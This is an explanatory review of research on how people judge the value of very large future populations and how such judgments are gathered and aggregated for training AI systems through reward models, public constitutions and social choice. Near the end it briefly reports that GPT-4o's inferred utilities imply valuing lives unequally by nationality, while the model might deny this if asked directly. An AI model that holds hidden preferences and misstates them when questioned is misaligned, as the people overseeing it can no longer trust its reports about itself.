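Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, objects that questionnaires are the wrong way to test philosophers' expertise. Philosophers consider a case as part of a theoretical dispute and can revise their judgment when someone finds a problem with it, which a five-minute survey gives them no chance to do. For example, a philosopher who considered the pushing case first may later have to defend their judgment to a colleague who considered it second.

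Horvath defends a related view, developed by Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, that philosophers usually argue for their verdicts on cases instead of just reporting intuitions. This fits much of the debate about the Repugnant Conclusion, where both sides argue at length. But some premises of these arguments may themselves be intuitions about general principles, so it matters whether experts' principles are more stable than their judgments about cases.

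The evidence on this is mixed. After presenting the trolley cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is morally worse than causing it as a side effect. This is the usual explanation of why pushing is worse than switching. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the switching case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the pushing case first. When the order of a second pair of cases influenced them in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent.

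Schwitzgebel suspects that philosophers chose principles to justify what they had just said about the cases. But he and Cushman did not find the effect again in 2015, when 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switching case first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. They did find that philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, depended on which trolley cases they had read.

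This casts some doubt on Broome's advice to rely on theory when numbers are too large to imagine. If experts sometimes adopt a principle because it fits their latest intuition, applying it to cases with 10¹⁸ people will repeat any mistake in that intuition. Philosophers' proofs are much less vulnerable to this problem. Anyone can check that Arrhenius's conditions conflict, whatever order they read them in, although the proof doesn't show which condition to reject.

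### Surveys of the professions

No good count exists of how many philosophers hold each view in population ethics. In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers answered an online survey of up to a hundred questions, but none concerned population ethics. About 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right, but a consequentialist can hold any view in population ethics. The joint statement by 29 researchers doesn't provide a count either, because its organisers were looking for people who agreed with it.

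Economists have given more precise answers about the distant future. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. They asked at what rate society should discount people's well-being merely because it comes later, leaving aside economic growth. The median answer was 0.5 per cent a year, and the most common was zero.

At a discount rate of 0.5 per cent a year, one life now is worth about 1.6 lives a century from now. The median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' survey of the public put the figure at 44. But the economists didn't necessarily have better intuitions, because their question isolated the passage of time, while the public compared pollution programmes and could doubt that the later one would be needed. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later surveyed philosophers too, and summed up the result in their title, *Philosophers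 and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

The economists' two answers give very different values to a vast future. Suppose again that ten billion people live in each century for a million years. At a discount rate of zero, they count as 10¹⁴ lives. At 0.5 per cent a year, they count as about 20 billion lives today, which is 5,000 times less. Experts who differ by half a percentage point might agree on most climate policies but disagree widely about how much to spend on humanity's survival.

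### Who becomes an expert

If experts on the long-term future value it more than other people do, their training may not be the reason. Someone who already cares about distant generations is more likely to study them, take a job on their behalf and stay in it. Agreement among these experts, like that in the existential-risk group Schubert and colleagues surveyed, may therefore reflect who joins the field more than what they learn there.

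Training may also leave earlier differences in judgment intact. Horvath describes a study in which extraversion, a partly heritable trait, predicted whether people thought free will was compatible with a fully determined universe, among experts as well as laypeople. If temperament similarly influences views about future people, a field that attracts one kind of person could reach a consensus that has little to do with the arguments.

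Researchers can separate the effects of training from those of selection by following the same people over time. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) describes a study that followed students in this way. The students' judgments about famous thought experiments changed, but the researchers found no sign of a special skill. They think most of the changes came from students adopting, without much deliberation, the standard verdicts they had to learn for class.

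Students of population ethics may be especially likely to pick up verdicts this way, because they learn one of the field's central claims under the name "Repugnant Conclusion". The name could partly explain why so many philosophers reject the claim. Jacobsson took their rejection as a problem for the idea that extreme trade-offs simply confuse people. But the name can't be the whole explanation, since members of the public who had probably never heard it also turned down a billion moderately happy lives.

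Philosophers may also feel drawn to answers they reject. On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen describe two studies of fifteen thought experiments in which people often felt drawn to the answer they rejected, especially when it was popular. In July 2026, Knobe and Hannikainen were recruiting philosophers for a further study. An expert who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion because of the arguments may still find it repugnant, and a developer who recorded only the expert's verdict would miss that.

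## Do better questions, reflection and deliberation improve the answers?

Philosophical training seems to do little to make people's judgments more stable, but asking a question differently can change their answers considerably. It is harder to tell whether the new answers are better.

### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) uses test scores to explain evaluability, which is how easily people can judge a value without comparing it with another. Suppose admissions officers know only that higher scores are better. If one officer sees an applicant who scored 610 and another sees an applicant who scored 590, the two applicants make about the same impression, because neither officer can tell whether the score is good. An officer who sees both applicants will easily prefer the one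 who scored 610.

Knowing more about the test helps. An officer who knows only that the average is 500 will think both scores are good, but will barely distinguish them. One who knows the best and worst scores can tell the same two scores apart, and the difference will look larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than from 400 to 800.

Futures with 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ lives pose the same problem. A researcher could tell people the largest possible number of lives, but the choice of that number would affect their answers. 10¹⁶ is one per cent of the way along a scale that ends at 10¹⁸, but both numbers are practically zero on a scale that ends at Bostrom's 10⁵².

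In an experiment by Hsee, participants set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a special computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced programmer and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. Those who saw both candidates offered the experienced programmer more, $33,200 compared with $31,200. A grade average of 4.9 out of 5 is obviously good, but it is hard to tell whether 70 programs is a lot without seeing that another candidate has written 10.

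Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated this experiment with 896 Americans, after a journal had accepted their plan. When participants judged the candidates separately, the salary gap was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 in the original. Seeing both candidates removed the gap but did not reverse it. The experienced programmer's salary rose from about $79,000 to $88,000 (converted from the study's eleven-point scale), while the other candidate's stayed at about $89,000. This still fits Hsee's explanation, because only the hard-to-judge candidate gained from the comparison. But Wong and Feldman say it's unclear which salaries are better, since seeing a rival candidate could also lead an employer away from the offer that best serves their goals.

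Another experiment in the same replication has a right answer. Participants chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3 per cent of participants chose that pair.

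Wong and Feldman showed other participants the two pairs as packages. When the sums were done for them, 93 per cent chose the better package, compared with only 36 per cent without the sums. Doing the arithmetic for people helped much more than putting the options side by side.

A survey about populations could also print the total welfare of each world, so that respondents needn't do the arithmetic. But supporters of the total view and its rivals disagree about whether welfare adds up the way gains and losses of money do, so printing only the total would favour the total view. Printing the average as well would be fairer, though it would still leave out views that put a ceiling on value.

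### What a comparison brings out

In *Beyond preference reversal*, Li and Hsee (2019) distinguish between finding a factor hard to judge and thinking it shouldn't count. People think a programmer's experience should count but find it hard to judge without a comparison, so it influences them more when they compare candidates. They easily notice whether a candidate belongs to a minority that faces discrimination but think this shouldn't count, so it influences them more when they judge one candidate alone. Four experiments supported this account.

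This is a good argument for using comparisons to elicit moral judgments. Someone who believes every life counts equally, but can't feel the difference between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, may come closer to their own standard when they see both numbers. But someone who sees two futures that differ only in population can also guess what the researcher thinks is important, and if they feel they ought to have a reason for their answer, the difference in population is the only reason available.

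Research on donations gives some evidence against this second explanation. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, Habib, Hardisty and colleagues (2024) asked British participants how to divide a possible £100 prize between two charities, each trying to raise £3,000. One had raised £2,930 and the other £300. On average, participants gave £35 to the first and £65 to the second. Other participants saw only one of the charities and could give part of the prize to any other charity they liked. Those who saw the charity near its goal gave it an average of £51, and those who saw the one far from its goal gave it £56, which was not a significant difference.

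In another experiment, Habib and colleagues asked whether donors *should* consider how much an organisation needs help. People who had seen three projects agreed about as much as people who had seen one, but seeing the projects together changed how needy they seemed. People rated the project farthest from its goal 1.22 points higher for need than the one closest to its goal when they saw them together, but only 0.25 points higher when they saw them separately. So people don't seem to have learned from the comparison that need matters.

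It may still have led them to the wrong charity. Another £10 won't necessarily do more good at a charity with £2,700 left to raise than at one closer to its goal, and a fundraiser can always set a higher goal. Donors seem to have used the number they saw as a stand-in for need. A comparison can therefore lead people to give weight to a number that is only loosely related to what they care about. In a comparison of populations, average happiness might be such a number for someone who cares about everyone's welfare.

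People's judgments also depend on how they are asked to give them. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, described pairs of programmes for treating a fictional cancer. In each pair, one programme saved more patients, while the other spared them a painful symptom. When people chose between the programmes or rated them, they favoured saving more patients in 60 per cent of the cases where they had a preference. Other people filled in a missing survival rate to make the two programmes equally ethical to fund, and their figures implied that they favoured saving more patients in 85 per cent of cases.

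People who answered both ways, about two weeks apart, showed the same shift. Filling in a survival rate probably makes people think harder about survival rates, and choosing may make them think more about pain. Neither answer is obviously their real preference, so a developer who wanted the public to care more about numbers could get that result just by asking for a number.

### Valuing one before valuing many

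*Unit Asking* (2013), by Hsee and three co-authors, introduced a simple way to get people to consider the size of a group. Donors first say how much they would give to help one needy person, then decide how much to give to the whole group. According to the paper, people start out insensitive to scope, so they name almost as much for one person as they would have named for the group. To be consistent, they then give more for the group.

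The effect has held up fairly well. A replication on the blog Data Colada found effects of 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original, though the smaller one fell just short of statistical significance. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) asked Americans to imagine buying Christmas gifts for 20 children from poor families. The average donation was $47 without the first question and $90 with it.

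Moche and colleagues conclude that unit asking makes people more sensitive to the number in need. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports a more demanding test that varied the group's size. In four studies with 2,045 participants, people did not give more when the group was larger. Unit asking gave donations only a one-time boost. Asking about larger and larger groups in steps usually raised donations further, but didn't make them depend on the final number. In a fifth study, people were asked to value a good instead of making a donation, and their answers were sensitive to scope with every method.

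Raising every gift by the same proportion doesn't change scope elasticity. Someone who would give $50 to help 20 children and $50 to help 200 has an elasticity of zero. If asking another question first doubles both gifts to $100, the elasticity is still zero, even though the charity receives twice as much.

The boost may not depend on thinking about numbers, because Moche and colleagues found that people also gave more if they rated their feelings before deciding. Perhaps answering any serious question first makes people take the request more seriously. Donors can also become more consistent by giving less. Moche and colleagues describe an earlier study in which deliberation made donors more sensitive to numbers, but only by reducing what they gave to a single victim.

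### Changing the threshold without changing the priority

Coleman and colleagues used a version of unit asking in an experiment on human extinction with 1,000 Americans (Study 3). Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be this century to deserve top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about extinction. Finally, they weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction).

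In Study 4, another 568 Americans answered similar questions. Some first had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reasoning, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. One example was a volcano that probably wouldn't erupt but could kill thousands of people. The researchers told trained participants to use this reasoning in the rest of the survey.

| | Study 3, no city question | Study 3, city first | Study 4, no training | Study 4, after training |
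|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction required for top priority | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose required chance was above their own estimate | 75% | 63% | 61% | 77% |
| Average priority against other issues | +0.54 | +0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Thinking about the city roughly halved the required chance of extinction, but humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city. Even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should, going by expected deaths, put humanity first at an extinction risk of 100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125 per cent. The median required chance was 9.5 per cent, 760 times that.

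The simplest explanation is that people adjusted their answers in the right direction without working out how far to go. Someone who has just written 30 per cent for a city will want to write a lower number for the world, such as 10 per cent. People may instead have reasons not to go by expected deaths, such as thinking that a city is easier to protect than a species.

Priorities in Study 3 hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people don't derive their priorities from their thresholds. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the city question raised the share of people whose own estimate met their threshold by only 12 percentage points. If everyone in that additional 12% had raised their priority by a full point, the average would have risen by about 0.12. It actually rose by 0.10, and an experiment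 of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

More surprisingly, the training in Study 4 changed neither the thresholds nor the priorities. Participants had understood it reasonably well, since 85 per cent got at least two of three practice problems right. They were also told directly to apply it, so anyone who wanted to please the researchers knew what to do. This suggests that people don't simply give the answers a procedure seems to call for.

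Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have fairly fixed priorities. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 20 per cent, unless participants thought that money would do little to reduce the risk. Researchers could test the first by taking participants through the calculation for extinction itself, letting each person supply their own figures for the risk, how far society could reduce it and how bad extinction would be.

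The training did change one answer, lowering the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. This is why more people thought the risk was too low to be a top priority. The new estimate is also closer to the 6 per cent found in a survey of experts. The training may therefore have made people more careful about probabilities without changing their values, although untrained Americans in Coleman and colleagues' other surveys also said 5 per cent.

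The groups that received no intervention differed from each other far more than either intervention changed people's answers. Both groups compared preventing extinction with the same five issues on the same seven-point scale, but one leaned towards preventing extinction (+0.54) and the other towards the other issues (−0.68). We can't tell why, because the samples, some of the wording and the order of the questions also differed. Two developers who each ran one of these surveys could have reported opposite priorities.

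### Telling people to think harder

Caviola and colleagues tried prompting people to reflect without giving them any new information. In their Study 3d, 482 Americans compared a civilisation of 1,000 extremely happy people (at +100) with one that had the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 who were less happy. Others compared 1,000 people in extreme misery (at −100) with the same people plus 1,000 who were less miserable. The researchers asked half of the participants for quick answers and half for reflective ones, as they had in the experiment that traded off happiness against population size.

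In the table, a rating below 4 means participants preferred the civilisation with the better average. This is the one *without* the extra people when the populations are happy, and the one *with* them when the populations are miserable.

| Welfare of the extra 1,000 people | Quick rating | Reflective rating |
|---|---|---|
| +90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| +50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| +10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| −90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |
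| −50 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| −10 | 2.27 | 2.46 |

Reflection moved every rating towards the civilisation with the better total. The overall effect was small but statistically significant, though it wasn't significant for miserable populations alone. Even after reflection, participants on average thought it better for another 1,000 people to exist at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable. Most philosophers would call this a mistake. Some participants may have misread the second civilisation as one where half the people had escaped the worst of their misery.

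It's also unclear which instruction caused the difference, because every participant received one or the other. The reflective group may have thought more than people normally do in a survey, or the quick group may have thought less. Participants in the reflective group were also told not to follow their first reaction blindly, which could have pushed them away from it whether or not it was sound.

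Participants then answered a general question about whether it is good or bad for new people to be added if they are less happy, or less unhappy, than the current average. This time they said adding the happy people was good (4.85 out of 7) and adding the unhappy people was bad (3.31). Among those who considered miserable populations, 35 per cent had mostly preferred the civilisations that contained the added people but now said adding such people was bad.

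People who compare options side by side can still respond to the wrong difference, and here the side-by-side comparison gave the less defensible answer. People saw two levels of misery and seem to have rewarded the milder one. The general question had no second civilisation to compare, so people could concentrate on whether it was good for someone to live a life not worth living.

### Reasoning on behalf of others

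Huang, Greene and Bazerman tested another approach in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019). They asked people to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision and to say what they would then want. When participants later judged the original dilemma as themselves, they were more willing to save more people at the expense of fewer, and to give money to a charity that would help more people.

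The veil of ignorance exercise works well when the same people exist in every option. When the populations differ, the instructions determine the result by specifying who is behind the veil. Take the choice between 1,000 people at +100 and a billion people at +50. If you are certain to be someone in whichever world you choose, you should expect a welfare of 100 in the first and 50 in the second, so you will choose the first. This is the average view. But suppose you might be any of a billion *possible* people, and not existing counts as zero. You would then have a one-in-a-million chance of existing in the small world, for an expected welfare of 0.0001, compared with 50 in the large one, so you would choose the large one. This is the total view.

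In Japan, an approach called Future Design asks some participants to speak for later generations. In the town of Yahaba, for example, some residents planned as if they were living in 2060, while others planned from the present. The two groups can then negotiate, which isn't possible when people only imagine leading a committee for future generations. Because people also speak for the present, the result is harder to dismiss as one-sided advocacy.

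Someone will be living in Yahaba in 2060 under almost any plan, but a discussion about settling the galaxy would have to decide whether to represent people who exist only under one plan. If everyone who could exist is represented in proportion to their numbers, most delegates will come from the largest possible future. Limiting representation to people who will exist whatever we do would exclude almost everyone from the distant future.

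In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected members of the public hear from experts and discuss an issue over several days before making recommendations. Ireland has used one on abortion and France on climate policy. An assembly could correct some of the misunderstandings that affect surveys. A participant who doubts that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people could ask an expert, and one who takes a welfare of zero to mean misery would probably learn that it doesn't. But members may also follow the most confident speakers, or move further in the direction they already leaned. Organisers would learn more by running several assemblies with different experts and facilitators, and checking whether they reach the same conclusions.

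AI can make some parts of deliberation much cheaper to run. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had small groups of British participants write their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred these statements to those written by human mediators somewhat more often than not, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

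A system that looks for agreement won't necessarily find better judgments about scope. If everyone in a group hears both 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ as "a huge number", they can easily agree on a statement that treats the two numbers alike. An AI mediator might be more useful if it explained the numbers in several ways and pointed out when a participant's answers conflict. But it would also have many more chances to steer people, since it would choose which conflicts to mention.

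### Improvement or pressure?

Researchers can first test a procedure on questions with known answers. Doing the sums for people passed such a test with the pairs of gambles, which is a good reason to use it wherever adding is the right thing to do. But that result doesn't show that the procedure also helps people decide how much an extra life adds to a world of ten billion.

Researchers could also add a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the number of moons around each planet, to the futures they ask people to compare. If people give the moons more weight when they see two futures side by side than when they see one alone, the format is probably making them use whatever differs. If they give more weight only to the number of people, that explanation is less likely. Participants might also take the differences as a hint about what the researchers consider important. To test this, researchers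 could tell some participants that a computer had picked the two futures at random.

Wong and Feldman suggest comparing people's answers under each format with their own goals, instead of assuming one format is better. For populations, a researcher could show participants their conflicting answers and ask which they want to keep. Most of those who preferred a world with an extra 1,000 miserable people would probably give up that preference once they noticed they also thought adding those people was bad. People who turned down extra happy people might be more divided. Some would decide they had overlooked the value of those lives, while others might decide they do prefer a smaller, happier world.

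The researcher should show some people the comparison first and others the general question first, then ask everyone again a few weeks later. If nearly everyone keeps the same answer regardless of the order, and still holds it weeks later, the procedure has probably helped them work out what they think. It hasn't helped them do so if the order determines which answer they keep.

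## What happens when such judgments are collected and combined for AI?

Even people's careful judgments about vast futures affect an AI system only if its developers collect them and turn them into something they can train on. Developers mostly do this by asking people to compare a model's responses or by writing down principles, sometimes with the public's help. Both methods can lose information about scope.

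### What a reward model learns

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score, and then train the AI to produce responses with high scores. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, note that many versions of this method build on the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that someone prefers A is

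P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If 75 per cent of people prefer A, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If 99 per cent do, the difference is about 4.6.

The gap measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. Nearly everyone would save 1,001 lives rather than 1,000, and a million rather than one. If 99 per cent choose the larger number each time, the reward model gives both pairs the same gap of 4.6. To find out how much better one outcome is, developers could ask about gambles, such as how many lives would have to be at stake for people to prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving them to saving 1,000 for certain.

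The scores also have no natural zero. Adding five points to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices. This doesn't matter for ranking recipes, but it can reverse a ranking of populations. On the total view, 2,000 people at a welfare of 1 are better than 10 people at 100. If the true zero were two points higher, the larger world would have a total of −2,000 and the smaller one 980, so the smaller one would be better. Comparing lives with each other can't show where zero is, so people would also have to compare a life with no life at all.

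### Asking the public for principles

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares responses using a written list of principles, or constitution. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to help write one. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

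Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how similar their opinions were. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. For example, if 95 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. This is below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the statement would be left out of the constitution even though large majorities of both groups supported it. The process is considerably stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule.

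The multiplication stops a large group from overruling a small one, but it also excludes principles that people disagree about. Participants in the population surveys disagreed widely about whether ten billion happy people are better than one billion, so a principle on that subject would probably be excluded. The constitution would then not cover the question, and it would be left to the trained model. Huang and colleagues also left the model to make trade-offs when principles conflict.

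For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each review between five and twenty prompts and rank four possible responses to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two agreed about 80 per cent of the time. It then revised some of the Model Spec's wording where they disagreed. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged differences in behaviour without weighing principles against each other. That is a serious limitation for population ethics, which consists largely of weighing the number of people against their welfare.

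*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes collecting values instead of votes. Each value goes on a card, and a "moral graph" records which of two cards people consider wiser in a given context. For decisions about the distant future, the graph could record that people consider it wiser to care about everyone who will ever live than to care only about people alive now, but it wouldn't record how much more 10¹⁸ lives matter than 10¹⁶.

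Developers also write constitutions themselves. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers helpfulness, the company's guidelines, ethics, safety and Claude's nature. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The company uses the document to create training data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that changes as the company learns from public feedback and from how people use its models.

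Neither of the two public surveys seems to have asked people to compare futures of different sizes. Huang and colleagues started theirs with 21 statements of their own. One opposed threatening humanity, but none were about future generations or how many people there should be. OpenAI chose prompts about how a chatbot should respond, and the disagreements it found were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A system that used these answers to choose between long-run futures would be relying on judgments about chatbot conversations.

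### When a small difference in the exponent matters

Suppose developers did ask people about different numbers of lives, and summarised the answers with a curve in which a future's value equals its population raised to the power e, called the scope elasticity. They then use this curve to choose between a guaranteed ten billion good lives and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 10²⁰ good lives and a 99 per cent chance of none.

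| Exponent | Value of ten billion lives for certain | Value of a 1% chance of 10²⁰ lives | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 10^1.8 ≈ 63 | 0.01 × 10^3.6 ≈ 40 | Ten billion for certain |
| 0.22 | 10^2.2 ≈ 158 | 0.01 × 10^4.4 ≈ 251 | The gamble |

The choice changes at an exponent of 0.2, because the gamble offers ten billion times as many lives at a hundredth of the chance, and ten billion to the power 0.2 is 100. If the gamble were instead a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁸ lives, the exponent would have to be above 0.75 for the gamble to be the better choice.

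A large enough survey might distinguish an exponent of 0.18 from one of 0.22. A hundredfold increase in the number of lives should multiply the valuation by about 2.3 with the lower exponent and 2.8 with the higher one. The bird survey, with about 280 people in each group, estimated its elasticity to within roughly 0.075 either way. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so narrowing that margin to 0.02 would take about fourteen times as many, or 4,000 per group. An estimate of 0.18 would then be just precise enough to show that the exponent was below 0.2.

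Vossler and colleagues' 2023 survey of American households gives another rough guide. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports its estimates that households would pay an average of $316 a year for a one-level improvement in the water quality of rivers and lakes in their local watershed, and $300 for the same improvement across a region about 25 times as large. The elasticity is about −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly ±0.035 if the errors in the two figures are independent. The larger region included the household's own watershed, so people presumably cared mostly about the water near home. But the survey was nearly precise enough for the choice in the table.

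Sampling error is the smaller problem, though. The payment surveys discussed earlier gave elasticities from 0.02 to 0.44, and the Herrin survey alone gave 0.33 to 0.82, depending on whether different people or the same ones valued the reductions. Changing the question can therefore shift the exponent by far more than 0.04, and the developers couldn't learn which question was right by asking another 4,000 people. They would also have to assume that a curve fitted to thousands of lives still holds for 10²⁰ lives.

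They might treat the two exponents as equally likely and average the results, but the answer then depends on the unit of value, which the survey doesn't specify. If ten billion certain lives are worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.63 with the lower exponent and 1.58 with the higher one. The average is 1.11, so the gamble is better. But if the gamble is worth 1, the ten billion lives are worth 1.58 with the lower exponent and 0.63 with the higher one. The average is again 1.11, so the certain lives are better.

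### Combining people who disagree

Even if developers could measure each person's view perfectly, they would still have to combine different views. Suppose four people say how many happy people it takes to make up for one unhappy person. The first says 1, the second 1.6 and the third 3, all within the range of averages from the population surveys. The fourth says no number is enough.

| Way of combining the answers | Happy people needed for each unhappy one | Would a future with 70% happy people be good enough? |
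|---|---|---|
| Mean of all four ratios | no number is enough | no |
| Mean without the fourth person | 1.9 | yes |
| Mean of the percentages they want to be happy | 2.5 | no |
| Median, halfway between the middle two | 2.3 | barely |
| More than half must accept | 3 | no, two accept and two refuse |

In a future of 10¹⁸ people, if 70 per cent are happy, 3 × 10¹⁷ are unhappy. Whether the system creates those unhappy people depends on a choice that might look like a statistical detail. The second and third rows use the same first three answers, but expressing them as percentages (50, 62 and 75) lets the developers include the fourth person, who wants 100 per cent to be happy.

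Taking the mean of the ratios lets one person veto every future that contains any suffering. The median prevents this, since the fourth person would have had the same influence by answering 4. That makes it harder to gain influence by exaggerating, but it also ignores how strongly the fourth person objects. With an odd number of people, majority voting accepts the same ratios as the median. Huang and colleagues' method could be much more cautious than either. If the people who accept no ratio formed their own opinion group, nobody in that group would agree to any ratio, so every ratio would score zero.

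A reward model would have a different problem. When people compare an empty future with one that has three happy people for each unhappy one, three of the four choose the populated future, so the model scores it 1.1 higher. If there are a million happy people for each unhappy one, the same three choose the populated future, and the gap is still 1.1. Unless people also compare the two populated futures directly, the model gives both the same score, even though the second has far less suffering for its size.

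*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. For our four people, the result depends on whether developers count the fourth person, whether they ask for ratios or percentages, and whether they use the mean or the median.

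The theory also shows that a group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three people rank these futures:

- Future A has ten billion people at +100 and a thousand miserable people.
- Future B has 10¹⁸ people at +50 and a billion miserable people.
- Future C has 10¹⁶ people at +1 and nobody miserable.

Three people rank futures A, B and C from best to worst. The one who goes by average welfare ranks them A, B, C. The one who goes by total welfare ranks them B, C, A. The one who wants as few miserable people as possible ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever future the system chooses, two people would prefer the same alternative.

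If people compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three futures the same score. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A comes first, C second and B last. Whoever chooses the comparisons can influence which future wins, even if everyone answers honestly. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of modest conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys more recent work, including proofs that alignment methods violate desirable properties under certain conditions.

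### Errors that everyone shares

The three people above have different values, and none of them has made a mistake. Other differences between people's answers come from carelessness or confusion, and averaging can remove some of these. Suppose each person's answer is off by a shared error b plus a personal error with a standard deviation of s. If the personal errors are independent, the average of n answers will be off by about

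b ± s/√n.

Suppose people who believe that every life counts equally give answers with an average elasticity of 0.6, although their own view implies 1, so their shared error is −0.4. If their personal errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average in a survey of 100 people will typically be within about 0.05 of 0.6. With a million people, it will typically be within about 0.0005 of 0.6, but it will still be 0.4 too low.

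In the number-line study, for example, nearly half of the participants put one million around the middle, so the average answer on a metre-long line would be about 25 centimetres instead of the correct one millimetre. Asking more people wouldn't reduce the error.

Majority voting also makes errors more likely when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 1,001 people each independently have a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. If that chance drops to 49 per cent, the majority is right only about 26 per cent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

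Replacing people with simulated citizens could make shared errors more common. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model profiles based on US census data to simulate a citizens' assembly. They then trained a small model on the assembly's preferences, which raised its agreement with the simulated majority from 73 to 91 per cent. Simulating an assembly is much cheaper than bringing real citizens together for several days, but because one model writes every citizen's answers, its mistakes may appear in all of them.

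### Do language models respond to scope?

Under Constitutional AI, a language model judges which response best fits the principles in a constitution, so its own reactions to numbers matter. A constitution might include a principle about caring for future generations without specifying how much more the model should care about 10¹⁸ people than 10¹⁶.

Mazeika and colleagues studied what 23 models seem to value by having them choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed each pair in both orders and used the choices to estimate each outcome's utility, or how much a model valued it. The largest models were fairly consistent, with fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes forming a cycle like the one above.

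They also asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity. By comparing curves, they estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model might deny any such preference if someone asked it directly.

On this curve, every tenfold increase in lives adds the same value, so going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ lives adds only as much as going from one to 100. If we count a future with one life or none as worth zero, a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives is worth the same as ten billion lives for certain.

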